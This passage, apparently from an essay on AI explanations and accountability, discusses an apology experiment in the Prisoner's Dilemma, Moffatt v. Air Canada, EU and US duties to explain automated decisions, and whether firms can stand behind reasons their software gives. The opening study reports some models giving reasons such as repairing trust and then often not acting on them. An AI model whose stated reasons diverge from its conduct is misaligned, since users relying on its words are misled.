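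Users who expected AI systems to act on the reasons they give would be right about some models and wrong about others. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Two copies of a model read how the last round had supposedly ended. Each could apologise and chose a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. Each then saw the other's message and reason before making its next move.

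After apologising for taking advantage of a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 99%, and Mistral Large 3 only 48%. In the same situation, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After rounds in which both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it had not (94%).

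The same stated reason was also followed by very different conduct in different models. When a model had taken advantage of its partner and gave repairing trust as its reason, the next round ended in mutual cooperation about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral. The models chose whether to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising changed what they did. But a user who learned from one assistant to expect better behaviour after an apology could be badly wrong about another.

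### Who had to stand by a chatbot's words

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a customer who relied on a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

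The reply was wrong. It linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept requests for the reduced fare after the journey. Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

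Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused to pay.

The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, and that the terms of its tariff protected it. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected all three defences, the last because the airline had not produced the relevant part of the tariff.

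Rivers understood the argument about agents to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a conversation. He added that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another.

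Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other party owed them a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this and awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

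Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on companies' liability for tools they had programmed in advance. Rivers needed to know whose website the chatbot was on, but not how it worked, which the airline had not told him.

The ruling binds Air Canada less broadly than a commitment to a reason would. The chatbot had misstated a policy rather than explained a decision. Rivers compensated the one customer who had proved reliance on its statement, and Air Canada remained free to correct the chatbot for everyone else. This fits Schauer's view that a stated reason binds mainly because others rely on it.

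Reliance also mattered in a later American defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim.

### Legal duties to explain automated decisions

Moffatt received information without any special right to it, but Applicant A may have to demand an explanation before he can dispute it. European and American law give some people the right to demand one, though the main duties to explain all concern decisions that someone has already made.

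| Duty | What the person can learn | What it requires in later cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law, as the Court of Justice read it in 2025 | Which personal data went into an automated decision, and how | Nothing directly |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | What part a high-risk AI system played, and the main elements of the decision | Nothing directly |
| US notices of credit refusal | The specific main reasons for the refusal | Nothing directly, though the notice can become evidence |

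In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

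The Court suggested that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose A learns that two years of experience would have got him an interview. If he gets that experience and applies again, he will naturally expect the interview. The judgment helps him to understand and contest the first decision, but it gives him no right to the same standard the second time. Because explanations of this kind encourage people to rely on them, a duty to explain only the past decision is most likely to disappoint people here.

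Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision significantly affects them and is based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as software for filtering job applications. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. The Act's rules were generally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

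American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the applicant the principal reasons, and telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons given to be the actual ones, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to her creditworthiness. A lender that relied on a post hoc explainer could therefore break the rule if the explainer listed a factor that was only correlated with the real one, as age was with ethnicity in Peters's example of the parole model.

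The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is a sufficient reason. It also does not have to accept her if she reapplies after working longer in the same job. But lenders have to keep records of applications for a time, and the same Act forbids discrimination. If a bank refuses Black applicants for short employment and accepts white applicants who have worked no longer, its notices will help to prove discrimination. The stated reason then constrains the bank indirectly, provided that someone can compare the files.

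### What giving reasons is for

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) dispute legislators' apparent assumption that an explanation from a machine would do what a judge's or an official's does. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law and ask which of them explanation tools such as LIME can serve.

One purpose of requiring reasons is to improve the decision. An official who knows she will have to justify a refusal works more slowly and carefully, and worries about what her colleagues and a reviewing court will think. Such concerns do not affect a prediction program, so requiring explanations for its decisions does not improve them.

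Reasons also support due process, because people can contest a decision better if they know the grounds for it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think current explanation tools contribute little to this. A chart of influential features can help an engineer, but most people would need an expert to interpret it. The firm also has a motive to choose an explanation that is of little use to a rejected applicant, because he wants to use it to overturn the decision.

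The third purpose is to respect people as agents, both those who make a decision and those affected by it. When a machine replaces the human decision-maker, only the people affected are left to respect. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues leave open whether a program can acknowledge anyone's humanity.

Finally, reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They make decisions easier to accept, guide other people, and bind the decision-maker as a precedent. Explanation tools are good at winning acceptance, especially now that language models can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that without a person who feels bound by what she said before, an explanation cannot work as a rule or as guidance and can only persuade. They cite evidence that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with a justification that has no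 content. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) make the argument at greater length in *Lost in Translation* and urge regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation altogether.

The used-car experiment supports part of this, since explanations made people more compliant and no better at spotting errors. The LSAT experiment counts against extending that finding to all explanations, because people who can check an explanation can use it to catch a mistake. The due process argument also seems too pessimistic in places. If a lender must name the actual reason for its decision and that reason rests on a false record, the applicant can get the record corrected, whatever kind of program made the decision.

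Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations cannot affect the decision-maker. This argument fits separate explanation tools better than language models that explain themselves. They allow that explanations might influence the people around a system, such as its designers and the firms that use it, but think this effect is probably weak and needs more research. The effect matters because those people are the obvious candidates to keep a commitment that the software cannot keep itself.

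### Can the firm carry the commitment?

*Moffatt* is the simplest argument that a firm can answer for the explanations its software gives. Customers deal with an airline through its staff, forms and recorded messages, and they hold the airline responsible for all of them. Unlike most software, a firm also outlasts a single conversation, keeps records, and has money and a reputation to lose.

A firm can commit itself without having complete control. A removal company that promises to deliver on Friday depends on its drivers and the roads, but it still owes its customer something if the van breaks down. Similarly, the recruiter's firm could stand behind the reason its software gave A, store it, and check later decisions against it. If the firm described applications by their factors, Prakken's test for precedents could flag a conflict like the one between A and B. A member of staff could then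 look at both cases before any letter went out.

The opposing view is that this leaves a gap, because the firm cannot control what the system does next. Suppose a language model gives a thousand applicants a thousand differently worded reasons. Nobody at the firm has adopted any of them as a policy, and some will conflict. The firm can compensate people who lose out as a result, but it cannot be sure that the next decision will fit what the model wrote to A. Retraining may not solve the problem and can have side effects, as it did for Pres and colleagues. The firm may also be renting the model from a supplier that can replace it at any time.

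It may even be unclear which organisation should answer for a decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers used to screen candidates. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the company could face discrimination claims as the employers' agent. The ruling gives applicants another party to sue, but the supplier may not know what reason an employer gave, and the employer may be unable to change the model.

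Both sides have a point, because answering for a reason is different from being able to act on it. Liability can cover a loss A suffers by relying on the software's explanation. It does not make the software treat B consistently, and it helps A only if he finds out about B. Liability might push firms to exercise more control, as when Air Canada noted the need to update its chatbot. It might also lead them to have their software explain less, just as courts sometimes decide without giving reasons. Or firms might attach warnings that every explanation may be wrong and does not bind them, which would leave A unable to hold anyone to the reason he was given.

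A firm could make a more modest promise that it can keep whatever the model does next. Under this promise, if an applicant points to a decision that conflicts with the reason the firm gave him, a person with the power to change the result would compare the two cases and either correct the decision or explain the difference. For the promise to be useful, the firm would also have to let someone, such as an auditor, see enough of the decisions to find the conflicts.
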